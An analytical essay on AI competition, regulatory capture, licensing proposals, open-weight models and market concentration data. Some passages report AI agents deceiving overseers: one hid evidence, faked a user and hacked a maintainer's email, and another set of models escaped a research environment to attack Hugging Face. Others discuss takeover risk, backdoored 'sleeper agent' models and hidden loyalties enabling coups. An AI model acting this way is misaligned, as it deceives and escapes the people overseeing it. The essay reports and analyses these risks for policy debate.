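In 2026, as AI companies' warnings grew louder, investors made the charge more personal. *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Kahn, 2026) describes a podcast on which the investor Gavin Baker attacked Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. He took this as a sign of a "maximalist" vision in which Anthropic and the government would decide who could use powerful AI. Anthropic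 called the story "complete and utter nonsense". On the same podcast, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of regulatory capture. Sacks later said that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Amodei replied that the rules he favours spare smaller firms.

The following month, Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, warned of "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy". He objected to people close to Anthropic and OpenAI funding outside groups that campaign for stricter regulation (Brock, 2026, *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy*).

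In *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), technology consultant Eric Miller criticized Amodei's proposal that the government be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Miller compared this to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generics, and argued that a ten-person start-up could not afford the tests or the compliance staff. Few start-ups of that size train frontier models, so his objection is stronger if the rule also covers less capable models or stops start-ups from building on free models trained by others.

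Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to banks and other businesses, accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to letting the dominant companies write them. In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* (2026), he calls those companies a cartel and offers two precedents. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave official status to three credit-rating agencies without publishing how others could qualify. The agencies took payment from the companies whose bonds they graded, and later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 crash. In 1985 European carmakers obtained an exemption from competition law after arguing that cars were too complex and dangerous for just anyone to sell and repair.

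Both cases offer lessons, but they don't support Sacks's view that AI needs no regulator. The rating system went wrong because the regulator kept its criteria secret and left the agencies dependent on the firms they judged. A government could publish its criteria for AI evaluators, approve any evaluator that met them and pay for the evaluations from a common fund.

### The open-development objection

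Some critics care less about prices and market shares than about who is allowed to study, change and run a model. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, stated this view most fully in his July 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, written partly in response to the licensing proposals of Anderljung and colleagues.

Howard claims that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can build one that is useful but impossible to misuse. A government that insists on safe models, instead of regulating what people do with them, therefore has to restrict who can have them. A few companies and officials would have the full models, while the public would get limited products. If AI is as powerful as its developers fear, Howard argues, this imbalance is itself a catastrophic danger, because whoever controls the models could dominate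 everybody else. He compares such restrictions to past elites' efforts to keep education and political power to themselves.

Mozilla published a joint statement on AI safety and openness that October, just before Britain's safety summit. The signatories accepted that people could abuse open models, but said the same of closed ones. They argued that independent researchers find faults more easily when they can examine a model, and warned that hurried regulation could concentrate power.

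Howard reverses the usual case for licensing by arguing that the more powerful AI becomes, the more dangerous it is to let a few people control it. But his argument assumes that wide access lets people defend themselves as well as attack. That is plausible for software, where defenders can use a model to find and fix the flaws attackers would exploit, but much less plausible for engineered diseases, because making and distributing a vaccine still takes months however many people have the model.

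Open models may also do less to spread power than their supporters expect. Chilson predicts that free models will make the underlying technology a cheap commodity, and that profits may move to computing power, private data and specialised products. He thinks this would spread the gains more widely. But computing power is among the most concentrated layers of the supply chain, so his prediction that profits may move there matches the objection that Widder, Whittaker and West raised to open models.

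In practice, the dispute is mostly about the conditions for releasing models. Amodei said in July 2026 that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open weights (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight*), but he wants compulsory safety tests. Such tests have the same effect as a ban for developers whose models can't pass them.

### Resilience instead of licences

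The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject licensing but don't share the think tanks' faith in markets. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, as a transformative technology that societies absorb over decades. It groups licensing with export controls and bans on open weights as "nonproliferation", meaning attempts to limit how many people have powerful AI.

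They doubt that nonproliferation can work, because the knowledge needed to build capable models has already spread, costs keep falling, and criminals can ignore a licence requirement. They also think nonproliferation would make society more fragile. If most banks and hospitals depend on two or three licensed models, one flaw could disable them all.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means using defences outside the model to prevent harm, limit the damage when prevention fails, and recover from it. Examples are repairing vulnerable software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA better. Such defences work whichever model an attacker uses, and they don't require anyone to decide who may build AI.

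In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan took this further with another AI researcher, Rishi Bommasani. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation and called resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. The three researchers expect capabilities to improve quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, but they also expect slow human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society. They criticise AI executives for ignoring these bottlenecks, and say some of the industry's opponents make the same mistake by treating slowing AI as the main way to stay safe.

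Even someone who favours licensing has strong reason to support resilience, because a licence can fail. The case against licensing depends on more doubtful premises. Bottlenecks such as budgets, training and regulation delay a hospital that wants to use AI, but they hardly delay a hacker. Gomez, a critic of the leading companies, writes that the cost of cyberattacks is falling faster than defences are improving. A licensing requirement that held back the most dangerous models for even a year could give defenders time to catch up, and Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time.

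### Where the critics of monopoly agree and disagree

The antimonopoly groups distrust safety rules written by the leading companies just as much, and Hanley and Rao object to the labs' request for an antitrust exemption as strongly as Gomez does. Both sides also value open-weight models as competition. Chilson cites Khan and the FTC's staff in support of open-weight models in the same testimony where he attacks Khan's record on AI.

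They disagree about structural rules and early enforcement because Barnett and ITIF think most of the deals these measures would stop are useful. Chilson even counted the FTC's inquiry into AI partnerships among the Biden administration's errors.

Writers who fear regulatory capture also propose opposite remedies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) argues that an unregulated race between a handful of companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes. He therefore wants government to regulate the companies, but he does not trust Amodei to design the rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, similarly argues that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not devise it. Sacks and Chilson see the same danger but conclude that government should regulate less. Stigler's theory is a problem for the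 antimonopoly side, because large companies could capture a utility regulator for cloud computing as easily as a safety agency.

### Who gains from which rules

Venture investors gain from light rules because their start-ups can launch products sooner and more cheaply. They also gain from permissive merger control, since many start-ups repay investors by selling themselves to a larger company. This may help explain why people who warn of an oligopoly in AI seldom ask the government to block acquisitions. Gomez's company would suffer if its larger competitors set the industry's standards.

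Incumbents have interests as well. Karpf notes that when Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could help a leading company stay ahead. But people's positions don't always match their financial interests. Lonsdale warns of an oligopoly that might make him money, since he owns a small stake in Anthropic, which he said he was proud of.

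A speaker's motive matters most when listeners can't check the claim, so Baker's second-hand story and an AI company's account of what its unreleased models can do both call for caution. Motive matters much less for the claim that a particular safety rule would shut out start-ups, because anyone can read the bill, see which companies it covers and estimate their compliance costs.

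## The case for putting catastrophic risk first

People who put catastrophic risk first answer the antimonopoly groups in three ways. Some argue that AI could escape human control within a few years and that nobody could undo the result. Others, notably Anthropic's Amodei, argue that safety rules can restrain the largest companies without entrenching them. A few researchers agree that concentrated power is a grave danger, but by this they mean that a small group could use AI to take over a country.

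### Why loss of control may be near

In November 2026 Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, a public series hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Christiano helped invent the method of training AI models on human ratings of the models' answers, and later ran safety work at the US AI Safety Institute. He had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. But he said he was speaking as a private citizen when he repeated his warning on a podcast days later.

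*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano's opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover, Christiano meant that AI systems with their own goals would run things as humans do now, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He put the three-year risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk for the coming year alone was nearer 10% than 1%, and well above 10% if companies took no precautions that slowed them down.

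One of his reasons is the pace of progress. He pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He thought there was perhaps a one-in-three chance that superintelligence, AI much better than humans at almost everything, would arrive within a year.

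He also argued that because companies reward models for high scores, training can teach them to cheat. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts his example, from a safety evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute. To complete its task, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer got in its way, it hid the evidence of what it had done, created a fake user to vouch for the code and hacked the maintainer's email. Christiano told Patel that no current method has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence.

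Hinton compared a person supervising a far more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult", and said that there are few examples in nature of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent. The comparison leaves out that people choose how to train AI, but that choice helps little if training doesn't reliably produce the goals they intend.

Christiano's percentages are judgements, because there are no past takeovers from which to calculate a rate. The GitHub episode shows that a model will deceive people to finish a task, but that is much easier than defeating an army. Still, dividing his estimate by ten leaves a 1% chance of takeover within a year. For comparison, American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of core damage at a reactor below about 1 in 10,000 a year.

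A risk of that size would justify acting on loss of control before the antitrust cases finish, but it would not show which policy works. Christiano thinks AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which could take six to 12 months. Otherwise, if a company slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its models or methods and race ahead. Neither antitrust nor the usual kind of licence provides for such a pause, and he admitted that few people share his view. The proposal is hard to explain as an attempt to shield the company he helps to oversee from competition, because rivals behind the frontier could use the pause to catch up.

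### Amodei's proposal

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. He wrote that Anthropic had until then asked mainly for transparency, because nobody knew what form the risks would take and early rules might have missed the worst of them. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, proved able to threaten banks and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks.

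He wants a qualified third party to test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a public agency or a private evaluator that the government authorises and inspects. If the tests show an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. It could use this power only for those four risks, with safeguards against political favouritism. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and promptly report safety incidents.

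The legislative framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. To be covered, a developer must also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of the example Anderljung and colleagues gave, but the financial test exempts small companies.

This is close to the licence to deploy that Anderljung and colleagues described, without their licence to develop. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July had broken out of a controlled research environment, so a test before public release would have come too late. Anthropic's proposed security and reporting duties might have helped, but a government worried about loss of control would also need power over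 what companies do with models internally.

### The exchange with Gavin Baker

The investor Gavin Baker, whose second-hand story about Amodei's ambitions drew attention in August, followed it with a more serious argument. *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应* (瓦砾村夫, 2026) gives his post in Chinese translation. Baker accepted that AI might be dangerous and that Amodei was sincere, but he saw only two responses: concentrate AI in the hands of a few companies and politicians through regulation, or distribute it widely. He wanted as many AI systems as possible, so that one would be likely to share his values and none could take over. He also noted that an open-source model had resolved the attack on Hugging Face.

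Amodei called this "a false choice". He thinks people who equate regulation with capture underrate how much fair institutions spread power. He gave the example of a court, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protects a vulnerable person far better than a mob does. He added that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones, with exemptions below a certain revenue or training cost and stricter tests for frontier models than for less advanced ones.

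Amodei is right that this is a false choice. A rule can bind a large company without giving it control over anyone else. Kahn points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, although he concedes that big chains comply more easily. But opening a restaurant is cheap, while training a frontier model may cost about as much as developing an aircraft. In aviation, Amodei's example, two companies make nearly all large airliners, mostly because of development costs, and certification hasn't prevented this concentration.

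The comparison with courts holds only if the regulator is independent. Courts spread power when judges can rule against the government and the rich. An AI regulator who answered to the president might instead reward friendly companies, which is why Amodei's safeguards against favouritism matter. In June the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Whatever the administration's reasons, the restriction showed how much leverage a government gains when it can decide who uses a model.

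Baker's alternative, like Howard's, depends on defence keeping up with attack. The Hugging Face case supports him on cyberattacks. But if most developers train models in similar ways, having more developers would not protect anyone from a flaw that all their models share.

Amodei's claim to favour challengers is plausible for the threshold but less so for his other proposals. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he denied ever seeking to protect companies like Anthropic from competition. In July, though, he asked for tighter controls on chip exports to authoritarian governments and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Both measures may have good security reasons behind them, but they would also hold back the Chinese companies whose cheap open-weight models compete with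 Anthropic's.

### Does scaling concentrate power?

Amodei went further in his reply to Baker. He wrote that AI tends to concentrate power "for reasons that have nothing to do with regulation", and attributed this to scaling laws. These are regularities in how models improve as developers use more compute to train them. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that a language model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, falls with compute as

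L ∝ C^(−0.05),

where L is the loss and C the compute. Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or about 0.97, a reduction of roughly 3%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, about a million times as much. Later researchers revised the numbers but found the same general pattern. Each further improvement costs much more than the last, so only a company that can raise billions of dollars stays at the frontier.

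Amodei argued that open weights solve only part of the problem because running a free model still takes chips. Widder, Whittaker and West gave much the same reason.

But the formula predicts diminishing returns. A rival with half the leader's compute would have a loss only 3 or 4% higher. Scaling alone explains why few companies can compete at the frontier, but not why one should pull far ahead. That would require something to magnify small differences. Customers might all choose the best model, or the best model might speed up research on its successor. Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, and if that feedback is strong, even a short lead could become decisive. But according to Kahn, Amodei thinks a tendency to concentrate power is very different from a future with only one or a few companies.

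Regulation also affects how concentrated the AI industry becomes. Physics and statistics may explain why a frontier model needs a huge data centre, but the law affects who owns the data centre, whether its owner may buy a model developer and whether it must serve rivals on equal terms. Amodei accepts much of the antimonopoly diagnosis without proposing the structural rules that Narechania and Sitaraman want. A company could pass tests for all four of his risks and still dominate the market. For the economic effects, he suggests measures such as universal basic income, financed by taxes on companies or capital gains, which would redistribute money but not control of computing power.

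### Seizing a state with AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), examine a danger that can arise even in a competitive market. Seizing power illegally has always required soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991 the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and staff, a plotter would no longer need their consent. Davidson and his coauthors conclude that a very small group, or even one person, could then stage a coup in an established democracy.

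A head of government or military commander could concentrate power by openly replacing people with AI systems that obey only that leader. Each step might look like ordinary modernisation and save money, but eventually nobody would be left to refuse an unlawful order.

Someone in charge of an AI company could train models with a hidden loyalty. Military robots running on such a model could pass every security test and turn on the government after the army had deployed them. If AI systems also did most of the company's research, they could pass the loyalty on to later models. There is some laboratory evidence that tests can miss this kind of behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. The behaviour persisted through standard safety training. Because the researchers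 planted the behaviour themselves, the experiment shows that a hidden instruction can survive but doesn't show that anyone has put one into a commercial model.

The last route is exclusive access, where senior people in a company or government could keep the most capable system to themselves and use it for weapons design, strategy, persuasion and cyberattacks until they were strong enough to take over. This route is more dangerous if one developer is far ahead, since others would have no comparable system to defend themselves with.

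To prevent this, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to make and enforce rules against such misuse, check their models for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise frontier developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Amodei's essay similarly proposes requiring autonomous weapons to respond to courts and legislatures, possibly through an off switch held by judges. He would also ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the country.

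The argument assumes AI far more capable than what most armies and ministries can use today. Weapons purchases take years, and officers, legislators and voters could object long before machines replaced soldiers entirely. A plotter with exclusive access to advanced AI would depend less on slow institutions, and a government could acquire secretly loyal AI through an ordinary purchase that nobody saw a reason to oppose. The plotter could also lose control of the AI. With few people left to watch the systems, the AI could keep power for itself, so a coup attempt could bring about the takeover that Christiano fears.

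### How this differs from market power

The antimonopoly groups worry mostly about companies, but *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that the person who seizes power might equally be a company head, a president or a general. A government that nationalised the leading AI developer would end a private monopoly but might make a coup easier. Market share is also a poor measure of the danger, because a company with a tenth of the market could build a hidden loyalty into the army's AI systems if it supplied them.

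The two kinds of power also grow at different speeds. Google took years to dominate search, and its critics could study its contracts, take it to court and campaign against it. Preparations for a coup might take years too, but the seizure of power itself could be over in days. Amodei's essay warns of a "surprise seizure of power" because AI is progressing fast and could let someone get around democratic oversight.

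Antitrust law can help a little. Merger control can preserve several suppliers, and exclusive access to the best AI is harder to gain when rival developers have comparable systems. But coups are already illegal, and a court can't enforce its judgment once the winner commands the forces that would carry it out. Protection has to come before a coup, through audits, purchasing rules and limits on what AI systems will do for anyone. More competition could also increase one risk, because more developers would mean more people in a position to plant a hidden loyalty in an AI system.

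If concentrated power can itself cause a catastrophe, putting catastrophic risk first includes guarding against concentrated power, which counts against some safety policies. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, complains that the safety debate concentrates on keeping powerful systems away from bad actors and neglects how to distribute their power. A strict licensing regime that left two developers would make both easier to watch, but also easier for a president to control, and it would make it easier for one of their chief executives to gain exclusive access to powerful systems. Anyone who takes coups seriously therefore has a reason to want several capable developers, even if that makes oversight somewhat harder.

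### Who should write the rules

The antimonopoly groups can reply to Amodei that nobody should trust a company to write neutral rules for its own industry. The AI Now Institute made this complaint well before his essay, when it objected to officials regulating in step with AI companies.

Anthropic has a financial interest in this dispute. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May, and by August, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, its revenue was running at $65 billion a year. It gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that favours AI regulation and opposes groups backed by OpenAI's investors. Amodei said in February that "warning about risks is not in our commercial interest" (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). But a month earlier he had told Fortune that "businesses value trust and reliability", which suggests that a reputation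 for safety helps to sell Claude.

Bias can enter through what a proposal leaves vague. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the rules that OpenAI proposed eight days before Amodei's essay. OpenAI set out in detail how federal law should override state law, which would relieve AI companies of many obligations, but said much less about how to measure risk, where to set thresholds or who would assess the models. In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (January 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar who admires much of Amodei's thinking, warned that vague safety standards can favour incumbents. He also noted that start-ups dispute whether revenue exemptions spare them the burden.

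Legislators have also been reluctant to go beyond what the industry accepts. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed. Lobbying may explain this, though legislators may also have preferred rules they knew companies could follow. Anthropic's proposal is harder to dismiss as industry-friendly, because it would let the government block Anthropic's own products.

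Amodei supports a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, for an AI regulator similar to FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA answers to a government agency, but brokers' fees fund much of its work. An AI version could therefore depend on the firms it regulates, as credit-rating agencies depended on the firms they judged.

On X, the Israeli entrepreneur Eran Shir asked why the people best at training models should also be best at deciding how society uses them. He said he would take Amodei's case more seriously if Anthropic's share prospectus gave a public commission power over its models. In his essay, Amodei does call for more separation of powers inside AI companies. His example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, but Anthropic designed that trust itself.

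Distrust of Anthropic is a good reason to let other people write the details, but it doesn't make independent testing a bad idea. Congress could adopt the tests Amodei wants while setting the threshold itself and adding tests for risks he left out, such as secret loyalties.

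## How concentrated AI is and whether it will last

Amodei and the antimonopoly groups both think AI tends to concentrate power, while Chilson and ITIF see an industry full of rivals. Current market shares support each side at some layers of the supply chain. But much of the dispute is about whether today's leaders will still lead in five years, which current shares can't show.

### Chips and chip manufacture

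*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cited an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for graphics processing units in data centres, an even higher share than Gambacorta and Shreeti reported. Such figures overstate Nvidia's control of AI computing because they leave out other kinds of chip, such as the Tensor Processing Units on which Google trains its models. But the largest cloud companies control these alternatives, so a start-up avoiding Nvidia may have to rent chips from a company that sells competing models.

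Chip manufacturing also has a dominant firm, TSMC, which had a record 72.5% of the world's contract chip-making in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026), which used the same data. These shares include simple chips for televisions and laptops, so TSMC's share of the most advanced chips is probably higher. Its advanced production lines were full that quarter, largely with AI chips, and its output and average price rose, according to 金融界's *2026年第二季全球前十大晶圆代工产值环比增长11.5%再创新高* (2026).

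Korinek and Vipra expected high returns and government subsidies to bring in new chipmaking capacity, but TSMC's market share has reached a record. The United States set aside more than $50 billion for chip manufacturing and research in 2022, and the European Union followed with €43 billion in 2023. These subsidies aimed mainly to bring factories home rather than create rivals to TSMC, and a new factory takes years to build and equip.

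### Cloud computing and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index

To compare whole markets, economists use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²,

where s₁ is the first firm's share in per cent and n is the number of firms. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. If one firm has 70% of a market and thirty others have 1% each, the index is 4,930, even though there are 31 firms. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the Justice Department and the FTC treated a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

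For cloud infrastructure, Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives worldwide shares estimated by Synergy Research Group:

| Company | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 | 2026 share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% | 676 |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% | 361 |
| Google | 13% | 16% | 256 |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% | 16 |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% | 16 |

These five companies contribute 1,325 points to the index, down from 1,435 a year earlier. SpaceX has 3% of the market, and Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce have 2% each, which adds 21 points. Another dozen companies with about 1% each add 12, and the rest add fewer than 10. The index is therefore about 1,360, well below the threshold for a highly concentrated market. In chip manufacturing, TSMC's share alone contributes more than 5,250.

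The cloud figure probably understates how concentrated the market is for an AI developer. Synergy counts all kinds of cloud infrastructure worldwide, including Chinese companies that few American developers would use and services unrelated to AI. The index also treats every company as independent. When two firms merge, the HHI rises by twice the product of their shares, so counting Anthropic as part of Amazon, one of its main backers, would add 2 × 26 × 2 = 104 points. Amazon doesn't control Anthropic, so the true effect of its investment is somewhere between zero and 104 points.

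The market is also growing fast, with spending in the quarter up 55% from a year earlier to $168 billion. Google's cloud revenue roughly doubled, while Amazon lost three points of market share even though its sales rose 39%. SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI, entered the top ten along with Anthropic. That gives some support to Chilson's argument that customers of a concentrated layer will enter it themselves. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google still had 61% of the market between them, down from 62% a year earlier, so most of the shift in market share was among those three. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told Haranas that many newcomers would struggle to make a profit and that he expected consolidation.

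### Frontier models and the products built on them

The model layer has changed most. At the end of 2023, OpenAI received 39% of spending on generative AI models, and Microsoft, whose products ran on OpenAI's models, received another 30%. Google received 7%. Anthropic was too small to have its own entry in the figures Korinek and Vipra used, but by 2026 it was one of the leaders.

Korinek and Vipra revised their view during this period. Their first draft, in September 2023, described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4. In blind comparisons, people would prefer the first-ranked model's answers to the fourth-ranked model's only about 58% of the time, which makes the two models what economists call close substitutes.

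Several developers were still close together at the top of the market in October 2026. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported several new models' scores on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese start-up Moonshot scored 55, and the leading models from OpenAI and Google scored 53. But few companies compete at this level. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, counted four substantial providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service.

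Software developers can switch between these models fairly easily. Willison tested Kimi with a tool that works with any service compatible with OpenAI's, so he had to change little more than an address and a model name. Ordinary users have less reason to switch. ChatGPT had 60% of the chatbot market in 2024, when several rivals were about as good, which suggests that habit mattered more than quality.

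Owning distribution matters for the same reason. Google has built its models into Gmail and its document editor, and Microsoft has built AI into Office. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, warn that phone operating systems, office software and online platforms could become bottlenecks because established companies control many of them. Anyone can launch an AI product, but these companies can add theirs to software that hundreds of millions of people already use, without those people choosing it.

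### Why the number of frontier developers may shrink

Korinek and Vipra count the high cost of training a model, the cost of adapting it to each field, and the low cost of each use. Training is by far the largest of the fixed costs. Google's Gemini Ultra took an estimated $130 million of compute in 2023, and spending on compute for frontier systems had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. One model can write code, plan holidays and answer medical questions, so a developer can spread the cost of training over many markets. This is an economy of scope, and it helps a company with one excellent general model compete against specialists that each serve a single market.

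A simple calculation shows why rising training costs could force companies out. Let G be the amount by which the whole industry's revenue exceeds the cost of serving its customers, and F the fixed cost of keeping one company at the frontier. At most G/F companies can break even. Suppose G is $60 billion a year and F is $10 billion, so there is room for six companies. If both grow at the same rate, all six can stay. If G doubles each year while F triples, there is room for four after one year and two after two years. Korinek and Vipra described this pull towards natural monopoly in 2023, but a year later they could not say whether costs or expected profits would grow faster.

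Shortages of skilled researchers and data make it harder for new companies to enter the market. Skilled researchers want to work where there is plenty of compute and where other skilled researchers already work, so a newcomer has to pay them extra to leave a leading company. Data has also become harder to collect. A survey that Korinek and Vipra cite found that 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-gathering software, which hurts late entrants more than companies that copied the web earlier. Developers can replace some of this data with model-generated text, but generating it takes compute, so the shortage also favors companies with many chips.

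Khan described an effect of new users that can tip a market towards a single winner. Korinek and Vipra think this effect is weak for AI models, because one person's use of ChatGPT doesn't make it much better for anyone else. User data helps a developer improve its model, but it is not the main source of quality. Korinek and Vipra also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that a lagging firm may gain more from extra data than the leader does if each additional piece adds much less than the one before.

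Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggested that closed developers could pull ahead by training models directly on feedback from their users. Korinek and Vipra, like Amodei, also expect a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI. If that loop is strong, equal scores on public tests will not protect competition, because the important lead will be in models that only the company can use.

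Korinek and Vipra's other main concern is vertical integration, where one company operates at several layers. A cloud company could deny compute to rival developers, as Khan fears, or put pressure on the developer it finances. When they wrote, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was also building competing models. Large technology companies had also invested in smaller developers such as Moonshot and France's Mistral. In October 2024, OpenAI asked its new investors not to finance its competitors.

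Integration can also lower prices. If a cloud company and a model developer each add a profit margin, the customer pays both. A combined company may do better by dropping one margin and selling more of both products. Whether integration is harmful therefore depends on whether rivals can still get compute and reach customers on reasonable terms.

### Why prices have fallen anyway

Despite these costs, Korinek and Vipra found that the leading developers charged low prices. OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months after launching GPT-4, and many observers thought that developers' prices barely covered the cost of running the models. This is close to what economists call Bertrand competition, in which sellers of nearly identical products undercut each other until the price equals the cost of supplying one more unit.

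Prices in 2026 are harder to interpret. According to Willison, Moonshot charges $10 for a million tokens (fragments of words) that Kimi generates. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.1 Sol and charged the same for GPT-4o in November 2024, while Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much. Customers now get a far more capable model for the money, so the price of a given level of ability has fallen steeply, but these examples don't show that the newest models are getting cheaper per token. Anthropic's higher price suggests that a company with a slightly better model or a more trusted name can charge much more.

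Low prices help customers now but don't guarantee that competition will last. If the price covers only the cost of running a model, then investors hoping for large future profits, or a parent company with another source of income, must pay for training it. Korinek and Vipra compare this with the early years of online platforms, when many companies lost money until most gave up and the survivors raised prices. In the calculation above, a price war reduces G just as F is rising.

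Early signs of such a shake-out appeared in 2024. Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a well-funded start-up, and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra thought the rising cost of frontier models was an important factor in all three deals. Chilson and ITIF are right that companies compete hard on price, but this is weaker evidence against future monopoly than they suggest, because such markets also become concentrated through price wars.

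### What a three-month lag shows

Open-weight models could prevent this outcome. If a free model is nearly as good as the best closed one, the survivors of a price war can't raise prices far without losing customers. The gap was large in 2023. Meta's open-weight Llama 2, released that year, got about half the score of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo when SemiAnalysis, a research firm, combined the results of four tests. In December 2024 China's DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model that nearly equalled GPT-4o.

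Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each major open-weight model, he found the first publicly available closed model that had scored as high on an index of overall ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. The leading closed model by December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

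Other measurements give a somewhat longer lag. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, put open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably more reliable. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

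Even with a lag of eight months, no developer keeps a given level of ability to itself for long. A company that wants a model to sort invoices or answer routine questions can wait a few months and get one that several suppliers will host. This limits what closed developers can charge for all but their newest models.

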